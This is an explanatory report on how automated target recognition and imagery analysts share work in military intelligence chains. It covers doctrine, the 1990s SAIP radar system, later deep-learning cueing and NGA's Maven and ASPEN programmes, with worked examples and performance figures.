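# How automated processing and analysts share the work in single-discipline intelligence chains

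## What are the steps between a sensor and an intelligence report?

An intelligence chain is the series of steps that turns what a sensor collects into a usable report. The sensor may be a camera on a satellite or a radio receiver on an aircraft. Its raw output, a file of numbers or a recording in a foreign language, is of little use to the person who requested the report. People or software have to make the data readable, work out what is in it and report the answer. Software now often does the first reading, and then specialists take over.

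The United States publishes much of its military doctrine, the official manuals that set out how staffs should work. These manuals describe the chain in detail, but practice can differ.

### One discipline or all sources

Intelligence organisations divide their work into disciplines, each built around one kind of source. The list in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 2-0, Intelligence* (2023) includes human intelligence, which comes from people, and open-source intelligence, which comes from material anyone may lawfully obtain. The two others that matter most here are geospatial intelligence (GEOINT), which draws on imagery and other data tied to a place, and signals intelligence (SIGINT), which draws on intercepted communications and other electronic emissions, such as radio conversations, radar pulses and telemetry from missile tests.

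The borders between intelligence disciplines are partly administrative. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JDP 2-00 Doctrine bite size* lists imagery intelligence and geospatial intelligence (GEOINT) as separate disciplines. US law includes imagery intelligence in its definition of GEOINT, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Geospatial Intelligence in Joint Operations* (2017) opens with that definition.

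The two main disciplines, GEOINT and SIGINT, also rely on different physical evidence. *Joint and National Intelligence Support to Military Operations* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2017) uses the term "observables" for a target's visible features, which GEOINT works from, and "collectibles" for what the target gives off, which SIGINT works from. A photograph can show a warship's length and the shape of its deck, and a receiver can detect its radar once the crew switches it on. Two chains can therefore follow the same ship separately. Their results often go into separate databases, and the Joint Chiefs acknowledge that this can slow analysts down and reduce the quality of their work, since they have to search several places for one answer.

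A single-discipline report describes what one kind of source shows. For example, an imagery report might show eight frigates at a pier. An all-source assessment compares that with everything else available, such as intercepted orders, agents' reports and the navy's usual habits, and judges what the frigates are going to do. The Air Force manual distinguishes the work before that comparison from analysis proper because, although specialists may examine the data for urgent purposes, it has not yet had a full all-source assessment.

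The single-discipline part still requires interpretation. The National System for Geospatial Intelligence's *Geospatial Intelligence (GEOINT) Basic Doctrine* (2018) gives the example of a group of buildings. A picture of the buildings is imagery, but the finding that they belong to a factory making a particular weapon is imagery intelligence, because someone had to interpret the picture to reach it.

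### The steps in order

American doctrine sorts intelligence work into six categories: planning and directing the work, collecting data, processing and exploiting it, analysing the results and writing products, delivering those products and helping people use them, and evaluating how well it all went. The Congressional Research Service (2025) described the process as iterative, with every phase continuing throughout a campaign. Within a single discipline, the path from request to report is shorter: tasking, collection, processing, exploitation and dissemination.

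Tasking settles which sensor will look at what. A commander's staff starts from a broad question and narrows it. In the Air Force's example, the broad question is the state of an adversary's air defences, and the narrow one is where a particular missile battery is now. A collection manager, the officer who matches questions to sensors, then compares the target with the sensors available. Can the sensor reach it? Will cloud hide it? Will the answer arrive in time? The Joint Chiefs of Staff make the last of these a sum:

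selection + tasking + mission preparation + collection + processing and exploitation + dissemination ≤ time available

The time on the right-hand side ends at the "latest time information is of value". If the left-hand side is larger, the manager should drop that sensor from the plan, however good its pictures are. For satellites, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) manages the requirements.

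Sensors and the people who operate them do the collection. The Joint Chiefs of Staff assign the US government's reconnaissance satellites, and the facilities that process their data, to the National Reconnaissance Office. Private companies also sell images. By 2018 the government was increasingly using commercial satellites as a primary source, according to the National System for Geospatial Intelligence, partly because unclassified images are easier to share with allies. But commercial orders generally aren't secure, so someone may learn what the buyer wanted to see.

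Processing turns raw sensor data into something a person or program can read. The raw data may be unintelligible speech, undeveloped film or a very large file of "unrectified" images, whose geometry has not yet been corrected to fit the ground. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, processing and exploitation take from minutes to days, depending on the sensor and the data link. Traditionally, the unit that ran the sensor also did this work. Better communications now let a centre far from the sensor do it, and let managers move staff from one sensor's output to another's.

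Exploitation means reading the processed data to find and identify what is in it. For a satellite picture, an imagery analyst does this at a workstation and produces written reports, annotated images and map layers. Doctrine puts processing and exploitation in one category and says trained specialists do both, but the Joint Chiefs distinguish two operations within it. Sensor-specific processing first makes the data intelligible to the human eye or ear, and a second process then translates it and gives it context. A drawing in their manual shows rows of ones and zeros followed by phrases such as "brigade motor pool" and "request assistance". Software has long been able to do the first operation for digital images, and target-recognition models now do some of the second.

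Dissemination gets the result to whoever needs it. Urgent findings, such as a warning of attack or the position of a missing pilot, should go to decision makers and all-source analysts at the same time, without waiting for a full assessment. This speed carries a risk of circular reporting, in which repeats of one finding look like independent confirmation. The U.S. Air Force warns that this can happen when several agencies pass along the same item. After dissemination, the collection manager asks the requester whether the answer was good enough, and if it wasn't, the request goes back to tasking.

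The steps don't always happen in that order. In a 2013 edition of their general intelligence manual, since revised, the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the example of a request for imagery that needs no new collection because a production centre already holds a suitable picture.

### One image of a naval port

In this invented example, a commander asks at 06:00 whether a neighbouring navy's frigates are preparing to leave port, and needs an answer by 14:00. The collection manager turns the request into two narrower questions, asking how many frigates are at the piers and whether anyone is loading or fuelling them. The manager then picks a satellite that will pass over the port at 10:40.

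A hand-off is a point where work passes from machine to analyst or back, together with the rules for that transfer. The chain below has several hand-offs.

1. At 10:40 the satellite photographs the port and sends the data down to a ground station. What arrives is a large unrectified file.

2. By 10:55 software has corrected the geometry and brightness and attached map coordinates to the picture. This is a hand-off from machine to analyst, and an easy one to overlook, since the analyst will take the coordinates as given. If they are fifty metres out, the report will be too.

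3. At 11:00 a target-recognition model searches the picture for frigates. It produces dozens of candidates, each with a box, a class name and a score. Each is a detection, a machine's claim that a certain kind of object is present at a certain place. Software passes on the ten that score above a threshold and drops the rest.

4. At 11:05 the picture appears in an analyst's queue with the ten boxes drawn on it. A detection that software shows to an analyst to direct attention is a cue. This is the hand-off that most discussion of automated imagery analysis has in mind.

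5. Between 11:10 and 11:50 the analyst checks each box and then searches the piers outside the boxes. Six boxes do hold frigates. The other four hold two coastguard cutters, a ferry and a tanker. The analyst also finds two frigates with no box, one under netting and one moored tight against a larger ship, and notices fuel trucks beside three of the eight. Each finding goes into a database as an observation, a structured record of what the analyst saw, where and when.

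6. At 11:55 software retrieves the past week's observations of the same piers. They show eight frigates each day and no trucks. Here again a machine's output becomes an analyst's input, and the words "the first seen there in a week" in the report will depend on whether that search was complete.

7. At 12:20, after a colleague has checked the draft, the analyst releases the report and software sends it to the requester and to an image library.

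The report reads, "At 10:40 eight frigates were at the northern piers. Fuel trucks stood beside three of them, the first seen there in a week. Confidence is high in the count and moderate in the activity." The last sentence follows Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine, under which analysts should communicate how sure they are so that readers can decide how much weight to give a judgement. The report includes no judgement that the ships are about to sail. An all-source analyst might reach that conclusion by adding an intercepted order or news of cancelled shore leave.

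Work can also pass from the analyst back to the machine. If developers later use the analyst's corrected boxes to train the model, each box becomes a label, a human-made annotation used to train or test a model. Labels depend on human judgement, so they can be vague. *AI Enabling Technologies* (Gadepally, Goodwin and colleagues, 2019), a survey from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, describes a collection of a million short videos, each labelled with an action. The label "cramming" could mean a student studying before an exam or someone stuffing things into a box. The label "frigate" is similarly vague if two analysts would distinguish frigates from large patrol ships differently.

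The cue in step 4 goes to a person, which differs from the Air Force's usage when it writes that satellites can "cue" other systems, meaning that one sensor's finding is used to direct another sensor.

### Scoring the detections

Suppose the picture contains 400 vessels, from dinghies to tankers, and only the eight frigates are targets. Four terms describe the model's performance.

- Recall is the share of real targets that the model detects. It boxed six of the eight frigates, so recall is 75%.
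- Precision is the share of detections that are real targets. Six of the ten boxes held frigates, so precision is 60%.
- A false alarm is a detection with no real target behind it, such as the box around the ferry. There were four.
- Prevalence is the share of examined items that are real targets. Eight vessels in 400 makes 2%.

Simply counting right answers is misleading when prevalence is low. A model that never flagged anything would be correct about 392 of the 400 vessels, or 98%, and would find no frigates. Prevalence also affects precision directly. In a fishing harbour with no warships, every box the same model draws will be a false alarm, so its precision falls to zero.

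### Why software came into the chain

The usual explanation is that one analyst can't keep up with the number of pictures. In the example, the analyst needed forty minutes for one port. At that pace, twenty ports photographed the same morning would have taken one person more than thirteen hours, and most of the reports would have missed the 14:00 deadline. Adding satellites makes the delay worse because every new picture joins the same queue.

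*Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), from Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, gives a shortage of people to process and exploit what sensors collect as the reason for automating. Analysts in earlier periods relied on telescopes, intercepted letters and spies, and sometimes had too little information. Drones, satellites, radars, cameras and open sources now supply so much that Dstl thinks it would take "millions of analysts" to get through it all, though that number is a figure of speech. The US Defense Department began Project Maven in 2017 to apply machine learning to the same problem.

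Dstl cautions that replacing scarce people with machines tends to reveal that those people were doing things nobody had appreciated. In the port, for example, the analyst looked at areas where there was no box.

### Who is in charge at each step

Writers on automation distinguish three arrangements by what the person does. A person in the loop approves each output before it takes effect. A person on the loop supervises while the system acts and can stop or change it. In the third arrangement, no person takes part. Gadepally and colleagues wrote in 2019 that recent advances in AI relevant to US defence had largely come in fields with a human in or on the loop, and gave email spam filtering as a task that might not need one.

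These descriptions fit steps better than whole chains, and a single chain can contain all three. The port chain, as described so far, has two of them. Software corrects the image and drops the low-scoring detections without anyone taking part. The analyst is in the loop for the report, which can't go out until a person has accepted every item in it.

Adding one more piece of software would put a person on the loop. When the model finds no frigate at a berth that usually holds one, the software orders another picture from the next satellite to pass. A duty officer watches the list of orders and can cancel any of them. At 11:01 the software places two orders, for the berths of the two frigates the model missed. At 11:50 the analyst's observations show that both ships are there, and the officer cancels the orders. If the officer had been busy, the satellite would have used part of its next pass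 to photograph ships that had never moved.

For machine-generated products, software does the exploitation, the dissemination or both without a person, although doctrine gave those steps to analysts. Even in a chain that ends with an analyst, a person's approval covers only what reaches that person. If the analyst had been short of time and had checked the ten boxes without searching the rest of the piers, the report would have counted six frigates, each approved by a person, instead of eight.

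## How does a target-recognition system cue an image analyst?

In the port example, software searched a picture and put ten boxes on an analyst's screen. Engineers call this automatic target recognition. Armed forces keep the designs of their current systems mostly secret, but one system from the 1990s, Semi-Automated IMINT Processing (SAIP), is publicly documented in great detail. IMINT means imagery intelligence. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, funded SAIP, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory led the work on its recognition software and analyst screens. SAIP's computers are obsolete, but much newer software still follows a similar order of work.

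### Earlier attempts

The problem of processing large numbers of photographs was already familiar in the 1960s. In the *Transactions of the Symposium on Photo Interpretation*, a speaker from the System Development Corporation, an American software company, thought it feasible to collect the photographs needed for weather and arms-control work, but how to process them all was an open question. The company was working on automatic photo screening. Holmes (1966), in *Automatic photointerpretation and target location*, considered photo interpretation one of the hardest processes to automate, though automating it seemed feasible. It was difficult partly because targets of the same class can look very different from one picture to the next, and partly because nobody had a satisfactory mathematical model of the background, which is often full of things that might be of interest on another day.

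By 1992 the US Army had a program running on real images. *Imagery Exploitation System / Balanced Technology Initiative* (Esch, 1992) describes how the software examined radar and infrared images before the analyst received them, so that each image appeared on screen together with the software's findings. Esch wanted the software to spot individual vehicles, a task that took up most of an analyst's time. The software also discarded detections on ground that vehicles couldn't cross, grouped the rest into possible military units, and compared each group's layout with known formations.

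The goal was to process an area of ten by ten nautical miles, about 340 km², in under five minutes with 90% correctness. In a blind test on 33 images, the software identified 2 regiments, 45 battalions and 36 companies. These counts include only successes, so they don't show how many units the software missed or falsely reported.

### What SAIP had to keep up with

SAIP worked on images from synthetic aperture radar, which sends out pulses from a moving aircraft and combines the echoes into a much sharper picture than its small antenna could otherwise give. It works at night and through cloud, but its pictures are hard to read because vehicles, like many other things, show up as clusters of bright spots.

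The system's designers planned for Global Hawk, a high-altitude drone then in development. Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997), in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, expected its radar to cover 140,000 km² a day, roughly the area of North Korea, at a resolution of one metre. They wrote that seven analysts and a supervisor then typically needed about thirty minutes to produce a target report, and that with SAIP two analysts and a supervisor could produce one within five minutes of receiving the data. They report no trial to support this comparison, so it is best read as a design claim.

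The five-minute limit came from studies of how to find mobile missile launchers. In *An Architecture for Semi-Automated Radar Image Exploitation*, Sisterson, Delaney and colleagues (1998) allotted two minutes to the software and two to the analyst, with a little to spare. The radar would sweep a strip 10 km wide and cover 2.3 km² every second. A new screen of imagery would arrive about once a minute, so two analysts taking alternate screens would each have about two minutes per screen.

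At those rates a screen must show more than 100 km². Sisterson and colleagues say elsewhere that a screen typically shows about 10 km², but they probably meant a square 10 km on each side.

### From radar echoes to a ranked list

Computers at the ground station first turn the raw echoes into a picture. SAIP then aligns the picture with stored imagery so that it can calculate the ground position of anything it finds.

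The next step is a search for bright objects, since metal vehicles usually reflect radar strongly. A fixed brightness limit wouldn't work, because a ploughed field and a town have very different backgrounds. SAIP instead compared each pixel with a ring of pixels around it and kept the pixel if

(x − μ) / σ > τ

where x is the pixel's brightness, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of brightness in the ring, and τ is the threshold. Suppose the pixel's brightness is 50 and the ring has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 8. The result is 3.75, which passes a threshold of 3.5. If the ring covered rougher ground, with a standard deviation of 15, the result would be 2 and the same pixel would fail.

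Engineers call this a constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) detector because adjusting to the surroundings is supposed to keep the number of false alarms steady. In practice the number varied widely. Sisterson and colleagues designed the system for 110 false alarms per square kilometre at this stage, which they took to be the worst case, typical of forest around well-populated areas. On their data the average was 170, and some places had several hundred.

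The detector works very well when targets stand a reasonable distance apart or the background isn't too severe, according to *An Improved Method for Detection of Stationary Targets* (Weatherwax, 2005). But a second tank parked inside the ring raises both μ and σ, so the first tank may fail the test. Later stages of the software can't recover it because they work only from the list of bright objects.

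SAIP then joined neighbouring bright pixels into blobs and dropped any blob too small to be a target. It cut a small picture, called a chip, around each remaining blob and measured features such as length, width and diameter.

Other modules compared these objects with information from outside the chip. Terrain delimitation considered the ground each object stood on. Object-level change detection compared the objects with those in earlier images of the same place, since something that has been in a field for months is less likely to be a tank. A third module dealt with man-made clutter, such as buildings, and a fourth with how the objects clustered. Outside contractors built all four, and the Lincoln Laboratory papers describe them only briefly.

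SAIP weighted the results and combined them into one score for target likeness. It dropped the objects below a threshold and ranked the rest. Combining scores can help a great deal if they measure different things. Novak and colleagues tried two scores based on different measurements of the chip. At a setting that kept 95% of real vehicles, one score left 21 false alarms per square kilometre and the other left 12. The two scores were almost uncorrelated, so clutter that resembled a vehicle on one often failed on the other. Together they left about one false alarm, though at a setting that kept 90% of the vehicles.

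### Naming the vehicle

The last stage of recognition tries to identify each object. *Discriminating Targets from Clutter* (Kreithen et al., 1993) describes an earlier Lincoln Laboratory design in which the scoring stage was meant to remove natural clutter such as trees, and the classifier then had to separate targets from other man-made objects. SAIP's classifier did this by comparing each chip with a library of radar images of known vehicles. The library held 72 templates for each vehicle type, one for every five degrees of direction, because a tank looks different to radar from the side than from the front. The software chose the template with the smallest mean squared difference from the chip, and marked the object "unknown" if even that match was poor.

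In tests on vehicles outside the training set, the classifier gave the right answer 93.9% of the time at a resolution of 0.3 metres, 84.1% at 0.5 metres and 45.4% at one metre. "Unknown" counted as the right answer for two vehicles that the library didn't contain. Global Hawk's wide-area images would have one-metre resolution, so Lincoln Laboratory added a processing step that sharpened each chip to about half a metre. This raised the one-metre score to 73.4%.

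Sharpened chips have nine times as many pixels, and aligning them with the templates multiplies the work by nine again. To save time, the software first compared the unsharpened chip with every template and kept the five most likely types. The correct type ranked first less than half the time, but it was among the five about 95% of the time. The software then compared the sharpened chip with the templates for only those five types. This shortcut made classification about thirty times faster but reduced the score from 73.4% to 70.0%.

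Even so, classification took up most of the computing load. Sisterson and colleagues estimated that the Lincoln Laboratory components would need about 1,830 million arithmetic operations a second, more than three quarters of them for sharpening and matching chips. They allotted 20 processors to this work, and the worst case in their design was 54 objects a second. In operation, one processor took about 2.3 seconds per object, so 20 processors would have handled fewer than nine objects a second.

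The designers had expected such overloads. The classifier took objects in order of rank and stopped when time ran out. The remaining objects went forward without a vehicle name, so in a busy scene an analyst might see a cue for an object that the software had never tried to identify.

### What reached the analyst

SAIP's last module compared the arrangement of the detections with known deployment patterns, such as that of a tank battalion, and marked each likely unit as a region of interest. The designers had considered giving analysts only these regions, each as a separate task, but that raised the question of whether analysts should see the rest of the picture only on demand or only by exploring outward from a cue.

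The designers decided to send whole blocks of imagery and use the regions as cues within them. One design requirement was that an analyst must examine all incoming imagery, "at least at low resolution". Screens with high-priority targets went to the front of the queue. The software also avoided cutting a unit in two at the edge of a screen, even if that meant showing some ground twice, because analysts need the surroundings to judge what they are looking at.

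For each cue, the analyst could see the proposed vehicle type, a confidence value, the sharpened chip and the templates that matched it best. The analyst could also consult maps, signals intelligence reports and earlier images of the same spot. The analyst still had to identify each object, delete false detections, add any objects the software had missed, and write the report. If the picture wasn't clear enough, the analyst could have the radar image the spot again at 0.3-metre resolution. SAIP also passed the analyst's decisions back to the change-detection module.

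The rule about examining everything could do little to catch targets that the detector had missed. The overview picture was reduced by a factor of twelve, so each pixel covered roughly ten metres of ground, more than the length of a tank's hull. A tank would have been a dot at best. Full-resolution imagery arrived on the workstation a little later, but an analyst with two minutes for more than 100 km² could inspect very little of it.

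### How well the stages worked

Novak and colleagues tested the detector, the scoring stage and the classifier together on data from a 1995 collection at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama. They used 1,528 images of military vehicles and, separately, about 30 km² of natural and man-made clutter, all at one-metre resolution. They left out the modules that used terrain and earlier images.

| After this stage | Real vehicles kept | False alarms per km² | False objects left in 30 km² |
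|---|---|---|---|
| Bright-object detector | 95% | 30 | 905 |
| Target-likeness score | 90% | about 1 | 30 |
| Classifier | 80% | about 0.1 | 3 |

In removing 902 false objects, the system also removed about 230 of the vehicle images the detector had found. The 80% also includes any vehicle the system kept as a detection, even if it mislabeled the vehicle.

These figures probably overstate the system's performance. The final false-alarm rate depends on three objects, and another 30 km² could easily have produced one or seven. The radar also imaged the vehicles separately from the clutter, so they weren't hidden among the trees and buildings that caused the false alarms. And the detector's 30 false alarms per square kilometre is much lower than the average of 170 that Sisterson and colleagues reported. If the later stages had removed the same proportion of those 170, about 0.6 per square kilometre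 would have reached the analyst, or about sixty false cues on a screen of 100 km², with two minutes to check them.

In spring 1997 the developers put SAIP in a military van and used it to observe two exercises, one at Fort Irwin in California and one in New Mexico. The images came from a radar on a U-2 spy plane. Over seven flights and nearly 24 hours of collection the system ran reliably, and the analysts "seemed pleased", according to Sisterson and colleagues. They don't report how many targets the system found or missed, so the exercises are mainly evidence of its reliability. Work continued on an enhanced version that had to recognise twenty vehicle types instead of ten, according to *An efficient multi-target SAR ATR algorithm* (1998).

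### The Air Force takes stock

By 2005 Global Hawk was flying, and its users had the problem that SAIP was meant to solve. That year the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, reviewed the technology. Its report, *Automatic Target Recognition* (Dougherty, 2005), found that false-alarm rates on one-metre radar images were as much as a hundred times too high to screen everything that one Global Hawk could collect. The Air Force coped by having the drone collect only as many images as analysts could handle, which was a small fraction of what its sensors could produce.

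The panel had results from independent tests of several developers' algorithms on images that the developers hadn't seen. These images were three times sharper than SAIP's and included varied backgrounds and partly hidden vehicles. The algorithms produced about one false alarm per square kilometre at a setting that found 90% of targets, and 0.02 per square kilometre at a setting that found only half.

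False alarms from trees and buildings were only part of the problem. At the 90% setting, the algorithms gave the name of a target to half of the non-targets they examined. Among non-target vehicles about the same size as the targets, the share was 90%. Dougherty pointed out that such vehicles could belong to allies or civilians. Signs of this problem had also appeared in SAIP's own test. The library had no templates for the Humvee, a light utility vehicle, so the right answer was "unknown", but the classifier gave a target's name to 110 of 194 Humvee images, most often calling them M113 armoured personnel carriers.

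The panel concluded that target recognition "can be an aid to, but not a substitute for, human judgment". It expected cueing to make analysts more productive without reducing their workload, because there was so much uncollected imagery to fill the time saved. It also reported that analysts resisted the tools, partly because their screens "often substitute one type of confusion for another". A later section covers experiments on how much cues help analysts in practice.

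For the near term, the panel recommended looking for fewer kinds of target, training the software on non-targets as well, accepting a lower detection rate, and keeping a person involved.

### What deep learning changed

Erteza (2021), in *SIS-AOP*, described newer cueing software from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear-weapons laboratory. Its task was harder than SAIP's in one respect, because it had to find anything resembling a vehicle, in any position, in a single very large radar image. Buildings, bushes, mounds of earth and the edges of rocks can all look like vehicles in radar images, and the software had no earlier image for comparison.

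The software takes in a radar image, prepares it, picks out candidate objects, removes the unlikely ones, tries to identify the rest, and sends out a list with labels and locations. Much of this sequence resembles SAIP's, and the initial search still uses conventional image processing. The main change is that neural networks now remove the false alarms. Sandia used its knowledge of radar physics in training to steer the networks towards the features that matter, whereas SAIP's engineers had to choose those features themselves.

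Erteza reported that false alarms fell by a factor of ten in very easy scenes and by a factor of a hundred in the worst-case example. That reduction would close most or all of the gap that the Air Force panel had described, if the software still found the same targets. Erteza doesn't give a detection rate, though, and software can always reduce false alarms by rejecting more of everything, including real targets. Dougherty's report had called a false-alarm figure or a detection rate "meaningless" without the other.

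In ordinary photographs, deep learning has often merged the stages. One network can return boxes, names and scores together, as the frigate model did in the port example. This removes the need for hand-chosen measurements and a separate brightness test, so a dark target is more likely to be found. It also makes mistakes harder to trace, because there is no list of objects after each stage that an analyst could check to find where a frigate was missed.

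SAIP's designers planned a library of 349,920 templates to cover thirty vehicle types under different radar settings and angles. Neural networks learn from labelled images instead of templates, but Erteza says it is extremely difficult to collect enough images to cover many types of vehicle against many backgrounds. The Air Force panel also heard of one programme whose recognition software performed worse after the sensor was updated before production, because the stored examples came from the older version. Sandia tried to limit this problem by using a standard image format and training methods meant to work across different radars.

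The analyst's role has changed less. Someone still has to choose the score at which a detection becomes a cue, and a person still has to check the cues. Sandia's software gives an identification only when the quality of the result supports it, and Erteza says the software is meant to ease analysts' workload by putting the interesting images first.

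## How do detections and analysts' observations feed each other today?

SAIP sent analysts' decisions back to one of its modules. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, wants to use such decisions to improve its recognition models. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, its associate director for operations, described this "virtuous data cycle" at a conference in June 2026, according to the government-technology news site MeriTalk. Computer vision software first processes the images and helps the analyst decide which ones to look at. The analyst then interprets their contents. NGA puts those findings into a structured form and feeds them back into its AI systems, so that later analysis will be faster and better.

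The cycle helps only if analysts' findings include things the software missed. If analysts mostly approve the software's suggestions, the next version of the model will repeat the last one's mistakes.

NGA has good reasons to want software to scan imagery before analysts do. Bredenkamp (2026) told a House subcommittee in *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement* that the volume of data reaching the agency will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, also told The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, that the objects his agency has to identify fill about 0.02% of the picture, while a face fills about 80% at an automated passport gate. In an image of 100 million pixels, 0.02% is about 20,000 pixels.

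Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp succeeded Whitworth on 5 November 2025, NGA announced. In May 2026 she said an AI "blueprint" for the agency would be available "very soon", according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). It had not been released when Baker spoke on 16 June, but he said it would also cover budgets and staffing. In July the agency asked companies for ideas about future analytic tools but posted the details only on a classified site, according to Camden's *NGA Seeks Industry Input on Future GEOINT Analytic Technologies* (2026).

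### Maven and ASPEN

NGA has two large programmes for this work. NGA Maven finds objects in images and video. ASPEN (the Analytic Services Production Environment for the National System for Geospatial Intelligence) organises the analysts' work on imagery.

Project Maven initially helped with video from surveillance aircraft. NGA took over the imagery part in December 2022, according to the NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), or in January 2023, according to the agency itself. In November 2023 Maven became a programme of record, giving it its own place in the defence budget. Its models detect, identify and track objects, and other military systems use the results.

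People confuse NGA Maven with Maven Smart System, a product from the software company Palantir. According to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025), NGA Maven is an imagery analysis tool, whereas Maven Smart System is for all-source analysis. Maven Smart System combines satellite intelligence with readiness reports from friendly units, social media posts and many other sources. In the port example, NGA Maven would draw the boxes around the frigates, and Maven Smart System would show the finished observations next to an intercepted order.

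ASPEN, a five-year effort to modernise production, began in May 2023. NGA's public web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists ASPEN's purposes as monitoring known behaviour at known places and searching for unknown behaviour at unknown places. For this, analysts need a baseline, a record of what is normal at a site. The search through the past week's observations in the port example was this kind of work, because it showed that the fuel trucks were new. Whitworth described ASPEN as "only partially based on AI", according to Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats*. He also wanted to extend Maven's methods from finding listed objects to noticing anomalies, such as a truck in an unexpected place.

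A baseline also needs records of absence. If analysts record only the frigates they see, software can't tell an empty pier from one that nobody checked that day. Even with better software, constant watch over every site isn't realistic. In May 2026, NGA's deputy director, Brett Markham, said some customers want to know "everything about everything all the time", but officials cautioned that this is still beyond reach, according to isstracker.pl's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*.

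The military commands adopted Maven well before NGA had integrated it into its own systems. In January 2025, Poulson asked NGA's associate director for capabilities, Trey Treadwell, about the delay (*The next year of AI target analysis*). Treadwell said significant integration had begun only months earlier. Maven had been built for the Defense Department's secret-level network, SIPRNet, but NGA works mainly on a top-secret network, JWICS. NGA also already had tools that did some of the same things.

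This separation also affects feedback, because organisations can usually copy data up to a more secret network more easily than down to a less secret one. Observations that NGA analysts typed on JWICS couldn't simply go into the training data for a model on SIPRNet, so some of the government's most experienced imagery analysts may have contributed little to Maven's early training. By May 2025, Maven was available on networks at three levels of classification.

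### The agency's numbers

Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, gave the most detailed public account of how Maven is doing. He said Maven had 20,000 active users, more than four times as many as in March 2024, and that NGA gets millions of detections a day. These are the agency's own claims. The user count is evidence of demand, but people can like a tool that misses a lot because they rarely learn what it missed.

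Analysts can check only a small part of the output. If "millions" means two million detections a day and a person needs ten seconds for each, checking them all would take about 5,600 hours a day, or roughly 700 people working eight-hour shifts on nothing else. NGA has about 14,500 staff in all. Many of the detections may be repeated sightings of the same object, and users outside NGA look at some of them, but probably no one reviews most of them individually. This is consistent with Bredenkamp's promise that humans will stay in the loop "on decisions that matter the most", which doesn't cover every detection.

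Whitworth also said that latency had improved by 80% in a year, and in the keynote he defined latency as the time the models take to run on new data. Defense One defined it much more broadly, as the time between an object's appearance and its detection as a potential target. In the port example, the model needed five minutes and the report went out at 12:20. Cutting those five minutes by 80% would get the report out at 12:16, while cutting the whole twenty minutes between the photograph and the detections by 80% would get it out at 12:04.

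The best-known claim is Whitworth's statement that a team of 20 at Fort Bragg, from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, had matched and even exceeded the performance of the targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 people. He didn't say what the team had measured, or where. The 2003 cell worked in a real war, against an enemy who could hide and shoot back. The Fort Bragg team also used Maven Smart System as well as NGA Maven, so it's unclear how much of the saving came from automatic detection in imagery. And the 20 don't include the people who labelled the training images. The comparison is some evidence that a small team with good software can do a lot, but it doesn't show a hundredfold gain in imagery analysis.

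In the keynote, Whitworth also described an exercise in which one unit's time from sensing a target to engaging it fell from hours to minutes. He mentioned an Army vision in which units would make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. Twenty people sharing that work equally would have 72 seconds for each decision, compared with the two minutes SAIP's analysts had for each screen.

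None of these figures measures how often Maven is right. NGA's web page lists improving models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance" among the objectives Maven has helped the commands with, but it gives no recall or precision and doesn't specify which test or which humans.

In the one independent check so far, the inspectors general of NGA and the Defense Department reported in February 2026 on how well the agency had integrated and fielded Maven. They found significant progress and said analysts and commands had begun to use it in operations, but their public summary includes no test of accuracy. They also found that NGA had no formal process for prioritising and standardising Maven's capabilities, and recommended one that would include a way to submit and handle requests. That gap affects analysts directly, because an analyst who notices that the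 model keeps missing ships under netting needs somewhere to report it and some assurance that a developer will act. NGA has also set up a task force to measure the return on its AI tools, according to ExecutiveGov's *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption*.

### From a finding to a record

An observation written as a sentence is easy for people to use, but it is hard to train a model on. "Eight frigates were at the northern piers" gives a count and a rough place but doesn't identify which pixels show the frigates. Structured Observation Management is NGA's method for recording findings as data with fixed fields. The invented record below describes the frigate under netting that the model missed in the port example. NGA's real fields may differ.

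| Field | Entry | What software can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Port, 10:40 | Find the right picture |
| Outline | Four corner points | Cut out the right pixels |
| Object | Frigate, from a fixed list of types | Group it with other frigates |
| Condition | Moored, under netting | Pick out difficult cases |
| Activity | None seen | Compare with earlier days |
| Confidence | High | Give doubtful findings less weight |
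| Origin | Analyst, without a cue | Separate it from confirmed detections |
| Area searched | All northern piers, full resolution | Distinguish empty berths from unchecked ones |

The software needs only the first three entries to make a label. It cuts out the pixels inside the outline and stores them under the name "frigate". Developers later use the remaining entries to decide which labels to trust.

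Converting structured observations into labels can fail in several ways. If the analyst records all eight ships in one entry with a count of eight, the software has no outlines to use. If the software copies an outline to another image of the same pier and the two images' coordinates disagree by fifty metres, the outline may land on open water, because a frigate is less than twenty metres wide. NGA lists improving this conversion among its objectives, so the process evidently still needs work.

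Drawing eight separate outlines takes analysts longer than writing one sentence, and the extra work benefits whoever uses the next version of the model, not the commander who asked about the frigates. Novelly (2026), in *AI skills are becoming part of the hiring baseline*, reported that NGA is also building AI and data management into its core job requirements.

### Paid labels and accredited models

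Analysts' observations alone can't supply enough labels to train models. They record what a requester needs to know, so they tend to leave out the ferries, cranes and fishing boats that a model has to learn to ignore. In September 2024 NGA asked companies to bid on a labelling contract called Sequoia, worth up to $708 million, mainly to support Maven and other models. NGA quotes an estimate that worldwide spending on data labelling was about $800 million two years earlier. Treadwell wanted to share the work with the Army, the Navy, the CIA and the National Reconnaissance Office, and said not sharing would be a "fool's errand".

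Contractors can draw boxes around every ship in a picture, but someone who knows ships has to write the rules, such as whether to count a frigate in dry dock or include the netting in the box. Analysts are the obvious people to write these rules and check a sample of the results. If they don't, contractors will label the same things in different ways and the model will be trained on inconsistent labels.

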